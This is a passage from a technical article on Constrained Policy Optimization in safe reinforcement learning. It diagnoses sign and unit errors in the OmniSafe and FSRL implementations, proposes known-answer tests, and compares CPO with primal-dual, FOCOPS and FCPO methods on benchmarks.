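| H⁻¹g | `x` | `H_inv_g` |
| b | `b_grad` | `grad_b`, with the sign reversed |
| H⁻¹b | `p` | `H_inv_b`, with the sign reversed |
| q and s | `q` and `s` | `scalar_q` and `scalar_s` |
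| r | `r` | `scalar_r`, with the sign reversed |
| c | `ep_costs` | `c_value` |
| q − r²/s | `A` | `A_value` |
| 2δ − c²/s | `B` | `B_value` |
| λ and ν | `lambda_star` and `nu_star` | `lam` and `nu` |

Both use twice the KL limit in `B`, which is correct for the bound ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The dual in OmniSafe's CPO tutorial still has the factor-of-two error from the 2017 paper, but the code does not contain it.

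FSRL differentiates the negative of the surrogate cost, so its `grad_b` is −b and its `scalar_r` is −r. It then computes ν as max(0, λc − `scalar_r`)/s, which equals max(0, (λc + r)/s), and adds ν times `H_inv_b` to the step instead of subtracting it, so the reversed signs cancel. With c = −0.05 and no damping, FSRL gets λ = 7.56, ν = 0.622 and the correct step (0.05, 0.0661).

### The sign of r in OmniSafe

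OmniSafe also computes ν from λc − r, but it doesn't reverse the sign of b. The sign of `grad` determines whether that is a mistake. OmniSafe's policy loss is minus the average of the probability ratio times the advantage, and its CPO code sets `grad` to minus the gradient of this loss. `grad` is therefore the gradient of reward, so `r` is positive when the unconstrained step raises cost.

Other parts of the library use the same sign. OmniSafe's TRPO code moves along H⁻¹ times `grad` and rejects any trial that increases the loss. The PCPO code uses r√(2δ/q) + c as the amount by which the unconstrained step exceeds the cost limit, and this formula is correct only for a reward gradient.

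The line for ν therefore takes its sign from Theorem 2, which minimises a loss, while `r` has the sign for maximisation. The ranges for λ and the constant in D_a also come from the theorem. With c = −0.05, the code tries to move λ_a into a range from 0 to r/c = −20, which is empty, and ends up with λ_a = 0. The other candidate, 10, wins the comparison. Then

> ν = max(0, 10 × (−0.05) − 1)/1 = 0

and the proposed step is the unconstrained one, (0.1, 0.05). It satisfies the KL bound, so the log would show nothing unusual there.

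Only the line search is left to enforce the cost limit. If the surrogates are linear, it accepts the fifth trial, 0.41 of the step, for a gain of 0.082 instead of 0.182. The consequences are worse for a policy that already violates its limit:

| c | Correct step | Step from OmniSafe's formulas | After the line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | (0.05, 0.0661) | (0.1, 0.05) | (0.041, 0.020) |
| 0.05 | (−0.05, 0.0661) | (0.1, 0.05) | No change |
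| 0.12 | (−0.12, 0.037) | (0.030, 0.037) | No change |
| 0.14 | (−0.14, 0.01) | (−0.1, 0.01) | (−0.1, 0.01) |
| 0.2 | (−0.141, 0) | (−0.141, 0) | (−0.141, 0) |

For any c between 0 and about 0.126, the proposed step raises the cost. The line search rejects any step that raises the cost of a violating policy, so it rejects every fraction of this step and the policy does not change. Larger violations lead to the same failure. From c = 0.2, the recovery step is correct and lowers the violation to 0.059, but the next update fails because 0.059 is within that range. The policy remains above its limit until sampling noise changes the estimates enough to give a different step.

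The error also affects updates where the cost constraint is not binding. With g = (−1, 2) and c = −0.05, the unconstrained step (−0.1, 0.05) lowers cost and is optimal. The code instead computes ν = 0.622 and proposes the step (−0.215, 0.066), which has more than three times the permitted KL divergence. After the line search, the gain is 0.178 instead of 0.2.

Changing one line to set `r` to minus the product of `grad` and `p` corrects the ranges, the comparison and ν. `A` does not change because it contains r². This diagnosis comes from reading the July 2026 copy of the code without running it. OmniSafe's *Second Order Algorithms* describes a version that splits the update into several functions, so users of other releases would need to check the corresponding line.

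The same documentation also has the wrong sign in the line search's cost rule. It lets the cost rise by up to max(0, c), so a policy already 0.2 above its limit could add another 0.2. The code correctly uses max(−c, 0).

### Episode totals and per-step averages

The table above assumes that b and c have the same units. In OmniSafe, `ep_costs` is the average cost of a whole episode minus the limit, but `b_grad` is the gradient of an average over time steps. The tutorial includes the factor 1/(1−γ) in its cost constraint, but OmniSafe's CPO code leaves it out.

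Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the average episode cost is 5 below the limit. Let the per-step cost gradient be (0.1, 0), so that s = 0.01, and keep H, g and δ from the running example. The unconstrained step (0.1, 0.05) raises the cost by 0.01 per time step, or 10 per episode, which is twice the available room. Dividing c by the episode length puts it in the same units as b, and the case test changes:

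| | c as an episode total | c divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| c | −5 | −0.005 |
| c²/s | 2,500 | 0.0025 |
| 2δ − c²/s | About −2,500 | 0.0175 |
| Case | 3, every step permitted | 2, the plane cuts the trust region |
| Correct step for that case | (0.1, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.0661) |
| Actual change in episode cost | 10 | 5 |

When c is an episode total, the update puts the policy 5 above its limit. The line search doesn't prevent this because it compares a rise of 0.01 per time step with an allowance of 5.

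After that update, c is 5, the test gives case 0, and the recovery step lowers the episode cost by 14. If the gradients stay the same, c goes from −5 to 5, then to −9.1, 0.9 and −13.3. These four updates raise the predicted reward by 0.117 in total. With matching units and the correct formulas, CPO would reach the limit after the first update and then move along it, raising the predicted reward by 0.607.

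In this example, OmniSafe uses the formulas for an active constraint only when the average episode cost is within 0.014 of the limit. If the units matched, it would use them whenever the cost was within 14 of the limit. The program therefore does little more than switch between raising reward without regard to cost when the cost is below the limit and only lowering cost when it is above. A benchmark that uses this code as its CPO baseline provides little evidence about how well the closed form works.

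The unit mismatch also hides the sign error, which matters only in cases 1 and 2. Correcting the units alone would make those cases common, and policies with modest violations would stop improving, so both errors have to be corrected together.

Dividing c by the episode length is the simplest fix because both programs also pass c to the line search. Multiplying b by the episode length gives the same step, but then the surrogate cost in the line search needs the same factor. For limits on an undiscounted total, the right factor is the episode length, which is 1,000 here, rather than 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at FSRL's default γ of 0.99. Using the right factor does not remove the estimation error that Dai and colleagues measured.

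Users of safety-starter-agents or Achiam's original code can look for the same conversion, which should be either between the line that subtracts the cost limit and the case test or in the calculation of b.

By default, FSRL also subtracts the mean from the cost advantages in each batch and divides them by their standard deviation. This scales b by a factor that varies from batch to batch, while c remains an episode total. To make the units match, a program has to multiply b by that standard deviation and divide c by the episode length. Standardising the reward advantages doesn't cause this problem, because scaling g does not affect the step.

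The estimate of c can also be out of date. OmniSafe's base class averages episode costs over a window of 50 episodes. The tutorial's example collects 20,000 steps per round, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the window would include data from the two previous rounds. After an update that raises the cost by 10, the estimate would at first rise by only 4.

In FSRL, the method for changing the cost limit during training sets `cost_limit`, but the update reads `_cost_limit`. Unless the parent class connects the two, CPO keeps enforcing the old limit.

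### Steps of length one in FSRL

After computing the correct step, FSRL divides it by its Euclidean length. This keeps the direction but discards the length, which the closed form calculated from the KL bound and the cost limit. In the running example with c = −0.05, the step (0.05, 0.0661) becomes (0.603, 0.798). Its KL divergence is 1.45, or 145 times δ.

With FSRL's default settings, the rescaling always makes the step longer. The damping adds 0.1 times the identity to H, so any step x that satisfies the damped KL bound has

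> 0.1 × ‖x‖² ≤ 2δ = 0.02

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length. The solved step is therefore at most 0.447 long, and stretching it to length 1 multiplies it by at least 2.2.

The line search has to shorten the step again, but its smallest fraction is 0.134. In the example, a fraction of 0.083 would restore the original step, so all ten trials fail and the policy stays at the last one:

| | Solved step | Step that FSRL keeps |
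|---|---|---|
| x | (0.05, 0.0661) | (0.081, 0.107) |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| Cost relative to the limit | 0 | 0.031 above |
| Predicted gain | 0.182 | 0.295 |

The larger gain comes from breaking both limits. In a training curve, this failure could look like fast learning.

How often this happens depends on the network. If h is the average curvature of the KL divergence along the step, a step of Euclidean length 1 produces a divergence of about ½h. The smallest trial passes the KL test if h is below about 1.1, and the full unit step passes if h is below 0.02. In the example, h is 2.9. Many directions in a large network have much lower curvature, so the line search may often find an acceptable fraction there. But the accepted step can then be longer than the solved one, in which case an ordinary step meant to stop at the cost limit goes past it. Only the cost test in the line search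 could prevent that, and with mismatched units that test hardly restricts a policy whose cost is below the limit.

In FSRL's log, a `loss/step_size` of 0.107 marks a failed search, because the program reduces the fraction once more after the last failed trial. A successful search never records less than 0.134. Removing the division and restoring the old parameters after ten failed trials fixes both problems.

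OmniSafe keeps the solved step length, but its line search has a smaller flaw. If a trial step's KL divergence is infinite or undefined, the loop skips the line that shortens the step and repeats the same trial until it runs out of attempts, even though a shorter step might have passed.

### Tests with known answers

The normal policy behind the running example, with means θ₁ and θ₂ and standard deviations 1 and ½, makes a convenient test case. An implementer can switch damping off, set δ to 0.01, and supply g = (1, 2) and b = (1, 0) directly. The function that computes the step should then give these results before the line search:

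| Input | Correct result | What a faulty program returns |
|---|---|---|
| H times (1, 2) | (1, 8) | (0, 0) if both policies in the KL divergence vary |
| c = −0.2 | (0.1, 0.05) | (0.071, 0.035) from the dual as printed in 2017 |
| c = −0.05 | (0.05, 0.0661) | (0.1, 0.05) with OmniSafe's sign of r |
| c = −0.05, g = (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.05) | (−0.215, 0.066) with OmniSafe's sign of r |
| c = 0.05 | (−0.05, 0.0661) | (0.1, 0.05) with OmniSafe's sign of r |
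| c = 0.2 | (−0.141, 0) | (0.141, 0) if b has the wrong sign |

OmniSafe's formulas give the right answer for c = −0.2 and c = 0.2, so testing only a very safe and a very unsafe policy would miss the sign error. FSRL's formulas pass every test if the implementer checks the step before the division. After the division, every step has length 1.

The test with c = −0.2 also catches other mistakes. The write-up by Safe RL Team gives the best λ as A/B, without the square root. A program using this formula would get λ = 100 instead of 10, and its step would be a tenth of the correct length. OmniSafe's PCPO code has a different error. It multiplies H⁻¹g by H again and stores the result as `H_inv_g`, so the first part of the step follows the plain gradient. For c = −0.2, this gives (0.1, 0.2), with 8.5 times the permitted divergence. The line search can hide this error. At c = −0.05, it shortens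 PCPO's step until the gain is 0.147, close to the correct projection's 0.15.

Four more tests cover what the table leaves out.

1. **Gradient signs.** Move the parameters by 0.001 times g and recompute the surrogate reward, which should rise by about 0.005. Moving them by 0.001 times b should raise the surrogate cost by about 0.001.

2. **Scaling.** Divide both b and c by 2,000 and solve again for c = −0.05. The step should not change, because the constraint still permits the same steps. In OmniSafe, bᵀb falls below the threshold of 10⁻⁶ and the program ignores the cost limit.

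3. **Line search.** Check that the first trial equals the solved step. Then replace the surrogate cost with a function that fails every trial, and compare the parameters before and after the update. They should be identical. FSRL fails both checks.

4. **Units.** Build a task with a single state and episodes of 1,000 steps, in which each step costs three times the first action number. The average episode cost is 3,000θ₁, so its gradient is (3,000, 0). Collect data, supply the exact cost advantage 3(a₁ − θ₁) and print b. A value near (3,000, 0) matches an episode total, and a value near (3, 0) requires dividing c by 1,000. A value near (300, 0) means that the program used 1/(1−γ) with γ = 0.99, and one near (1, 0) means that it standardised the advantages. With 20,000 recorded steps, sampling error in the first component is about 1 per cent, far too small to confuse these answers.

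## What solving for the multipliers at every update gains and costs

The large family of *primal-dual* methods keeps a running value of ν instead of solving for it. These methods use that value to penalise cost in the next policy update, then adjust it by a learning rate times the current violation. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, the penalty baselines mentioned earlier, work this way.

### Carrying the price from one update to the next

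Achiam and colleagues built a primal-dual method that matches CPO as closely as possible. With w = g − νb, its two rules are

> x = √(2δ/(wᵀH⁻¹w)) H⁻¹w
>
> new ν = max(0, ν + αc)

where α is the learning rate. The first rule is also CPO's step whenever the KL bound is active, so the two methods then differ only in ν.

For a single cost limit, the slope of the dual function in ν is (r − sν)/λ + c. The first term equals bᵀx, the change in cost from the next step, and the second is the current violation. CPO raises ν until the two sum to zero. The primal-dual rule updates ν using c alone, so it responds to existing violations but does not account for the one the next step will cause.

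Suppose that in the running example g, b and H never change, all predictions are exact, and the policy starts 0.1 below its limit with ν = 0 and α = 2.

| Updates taken | c, CPO | Next ν, CPO | c, primal-dual | Next ν, primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.341 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | −0.019 | 3.15 |
| 14 | 0 | 1 | −0.571 | 0.45 |

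CPO reaches the limit after one update and then moves along it. The primal-dual method reaches the limit just as quickly, but goes past it because ν is still zero. Because of this lag, the violation is 0.341 by the time ν reaches 1, the value that would hold the cost steady. An overshoot follows, because ν keeps growing while the policy is above its limit. ν is 3.15 when the cost returns to the limit, and the cost then falls far below it.

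A higher learning rate shortens the lag. With α = 10, the violation peaks at 0.2, but ν climbs to 5.7. This example exaggerates the swings because it holds the gradients constant. In a real network, g and b change with the policy, which can damp the swings.

Accumulating past violations in the multiplier also makes the update less sensitive to noise in a single batch. Suppose the policy is exactly at its limit but a noisy batch gives c = 0.05. CPO computes ν = 1.38 and takes a step that lowers the cost by 0.05. The primal-dual rule with α = 2 moves ν only from 1 to 1.1, and the next step lowers the cost by 0.014.

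Carrying ν from one update to the next also corrects persistent errors. If every update raises the cost by 0.02 more than predicted, perhaps because the new policy visits different states, each CPO update targets the limit but ends 0.02 above it. A carried ν keeps rising until the average violation is zero.

### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues compared the two methods on Circle and on a second task, Gather, where a robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. They tested the point robot and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid on Circle only. On Circle, the cost limit was 5 for the point robot and 10 for the other two. On Gather, it was 0.1 for the point robot and 0.2 for the ant. Both methods used δ = 0.01 and the same line search. The curves average 5 runs for the point robot and 10 for the others.

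CPO roughly enforced the limit in all five settings, most closely with the point robot. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. On Circle, the ant's cost stayed near or below the limit until around update 350, so nothing drove ν up. The ant then learned to run, and its cost rose sharply.

Starting with a high ν did not solve the problem. With an initial value of 1,000, the point robot met its limits but earned much less reward, because the learning rate made ν fall too slowly. On Circle, c can never be below −5, so, with α = 0.01, ν falls by at most 0.05 per update and would need at least 20,000 updates to reach zero.

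The comparison is fair in its design but narrow. Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one.

Most of the curves also show something other than the true cost. In every setting except the point robot on Gather, both methods worked with the stricter, *shaped* cost,

> C⁺ = C + Δ

where Δ is the learned risk estimate described earlier (multiplied by 0.01 for the ant on Gather). Because Δ is never negative, the true cost is at most the plotted one. A primal-dual curve above the limit therefore does not prove that the robot broke the real limit, and CPO's close tracking on Circle is tracking of a stricter limit than the one the user cares about.

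Shaping helps the solve because the shaped cost already rises as a robot nears the edge of its strip, where the b computed from the true cost may still be close to zero. But a primal-dual method can use the same shaping, so CPO's better adherence to the true limit with shaping is not a reason to solve for ν.

They also trained TRPO with a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 on the shaped cost. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward cost and is presumably a typo.) For the ant on Circle, a penalty of 1 led to high reward but very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward. Similarly, in the running example, any fixed ν below 1 raises the cost at every update, and any fixed ν above 1 lowers it.

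Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped this sensitivity more thoroughly in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs for each. The best penalty depended on the task and the cost limit, and results varied widely between runs. For a simulated ant with a speed limit, the fixed penalty they selected for a cost limit of 25 gave an average return of −2,602, while a carried ν gave 3,387 with a cost slightly above the cost limit.

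### Benchmarks since then

Most recent comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated tasks. In the velocity tasks, robots run forward and incur a cost for going too fast. In the navigation tasks, they reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, and training usually lasts ten million steps.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for the library's own implementations. Its comparison of CPO with TRPO-Lag is the closest modern counterpart to the 2017 comparison, because TRPO-Lag also takes trust-region steps but carries ν over from one update to the next. *CSPO* ran CPO in the same library, with five runs per task. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained CPO once per task and evaluated the result with ten random seeds. Its main text does not name the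 implementation.

Each cell below gives return, then cost. The navigation rows in the OmniSafe columns are for level 1, whose returns are closest to those in the other two papers.

| Task | CPO, OmniSafe | TRPO-Lag, OmniSafe | CPO, *CSPO* | CPO, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 3,099; 14.1 | 3,042; 19.5 | 3,056; 19.6 | 3,031; 14.3 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 6,465; 0.2 | 6,551; 59.6 | 6,213; 18.3 | 6,388; 0.2 |
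| Hopper, velocity | 1,714; 13.4 | 1,392; 11.2 | 1,639; 28.1 | Not tested |
| Point robot, goal | 20.5; 28.8 | 18.5; 23.0 | 22.6; 26.9 | 20.0; 26.5 |
| Car, goal | 25.5; 43.3 | 27.0; 26.8 | 26.7; 27.4 | 22.5; 30.3 |
| Point robot, button | 4.0; 40.0 | 6.9; 31.2 | 7.0; 25.0 | Not tested |
| Car, button | 0.8; 37.9 | −0.4; 37.5 | 0.9; 33.3 | Not tested |

On OmniSafe's six velocity tasks, CPO's average cost was within the limit on all six and TRPO-Lag's on five. On its eight navigation tasks, CPO exceeded the limit on all eight, with a mean cost of 40, while TRPO-Lag met it on two, with a mean of 29. TRPO-Lag, which carries ν between updates, therefore did better on navigation, the opposite of the 2017 result.

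This is weak evidence against solving for ν, because the errors in OmniSafe's code, if the benchmark runs contain them, would keep CPO from stopping at the limit. The humanoid's cost of 0.2 is consistent with those errors, since a correct solve would normally let the cost rise to the limit of 25 if doing so increased the reward. The results in *CSPO* are doubtful for the same reason. Those of Sun and colleagues may be too, as their humanoid's cost is almost identical to OmniSafe's.

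There is better evidence that carried multipliers work well by the end of training. On the seven tasks in the table, final costs in *CSPO* ranged from 18.3 to 33.3 for CPO and from 22.0 to 26.8 for PPO-Lag. The updates were not matched as they were in 2017, because the KL threshold was 0.02 for PPO-Lag and 0.01 for CPO. Spoor and colleagues, who also used OmniSafe but did not run CPO, trained PPO-Lag for 35 million steps per run. At a limit of 25, its average cost was within 3 of the limit on seven of eight tasks. Both results fit the argument that a carried ν removes persistent errors.

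Averages from the end of training don't show how a method behaved earlier, and CPO's main claimed advantage applies to every update. Researchers have also tried to reduce the lag without solving the dual. The PID rule, which Spoor and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, sets ν from the current violation and its recent rise as well as the accumulated total. Spoor and colleagues tested this rule without the term for the rise and found that neither it nor the simpler rule was consistently better. The better rule for a given task could change with the cost limit.

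CSPO partly returns to CPO's way of computing the multiplier. In CPO, ν is r/s + λc/s when the limit is active. CSPO carries a multiplier from one update to the next, as usual, but adds a fraction of c/‖b‖² to it whenever the policy violates its limit. This addition is a Euclidean version of the second term in CPO's formula, recomputed from each batch's violation and gradient. CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks in the paper, and on most of them it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit.

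### The case against the second-order solve

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, object that CPO combines three kinds of error: sampling error, the error of the linear and quadratic approximations, and the error of conjugate gradients. These errors lead to violations, and recovering from them uses up samples. Their alternative, FOCOPS, first finds the best new policy without regard to what the network can represent. This policy has the form

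> π\*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp((A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ)

so it favours actions with a high advantage after the cost penalty. FOCOPS then fits the network to π\* by gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues say that this eliminates the second and third errors and that FOCOPS outperforms CPO on simulated locomotion.

The fit does not set the step from a quadratic model alone. But if we expand its loss to second order around the current policy, the minimum is at CPO's step, H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ, up to a constant that λ can absorb. So for small updates, gradient descent is solving the same linear system that CPO solves with conjugate gradients, and it can also stop too early.

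FOCOPS also doesn't solve for the multipliers at each update. Computing them exactly would require a sum or integral over all actions in every state, so Zhang and colleagues choose a fixed λ by search and update ν with the primal-dual rule. They derive that rule from the full slope of the dual, but set the predicted change in cost to zero on the grounds that the new policy is close to the old one. Dropping this term brings back the lag. Fixing λ can also leave part of the KL allowance unused. In the running example at c = 0, λ = 10 and ν = 1 give the step (0, 0.05), which uses only half of the allowance.

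Later comparisons do not show FOCOPS to be clearly better than CPO. In OmniSafe's table, FOCOPS earned a higher return than CPO on four of the six velocity tasks, but it exceeded the cost limit on one velocity task and on seven of the eight navigation tasks. Sun and colleagues measured a cost of 84 for FOCOPS and 15 for CPO with the point robot on Circle.

Sun and colleagues, who argue for first-order updates, report that CPO's Fisher calculations lengthen training by 22 to 32 per cent, but they do not break this figure down in the main text. The increase is modest, and using fewer states in the Fisher products can reduce it. On a physical robot, collecting data would probably take far longer than solving for the update.

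Their method, FCPO, met the limit on six of eight tasks, against four for CPO, and earned more reward on all eight. The largest gaps were on two velocity tasks. FCPO earned 147 on the swimmer and 3,053 on the two-legged half-cheetah, while CPO earned 39 and 1,844. But each result comes from a single training run. OmniSafe's CPO averaged 65 on the swimmer, with a standard deviation of 43, and 2,786 on the half-cheetah, so Sun and colleagues' CPO runs may have been unusually poor. Their CPO figures for the car on Circle are also identical to their figures for P3O, another baseline, which suggests a copying error.

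Recovery uses up samples, but primal-dual methods have a similar drawback. In the example at the start of this section, the primal-dual method keeps ν above 1 for nine updates in a row, first repairing its violation and then overshooting in the other direction. From the same peak of 0.341, CPO would need two recovery steps and one ordinary update.

FCPO replaces the hard limit with a fixed penalty σ for each unit of cost above the limit, so every update problem has a solution and no separate recovery step is needed. It solves each problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which updates the policy, a slack variable for each limit and the multipliers in turn. If σ is at least as large as the optimal ν, the penalty gives the same solution as the hard limit.

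This idea does not depend on first-order updates. In CPO's update problem, the penalty means that ν may not exceed σ. A program could keep the closed form, use ν = σ whenever the closed-form ν exceeds σ or the problem is infeasible, and set λ so that the step reaches the trust region's boundary. With σ = 5 and c = 0.2, the running example gives the step (−0.137, 0.017). This step leaves a violation of 0.063 and loses 0.103 of reward, compared with 0.059 and 0.141 for CPO's recovery step.
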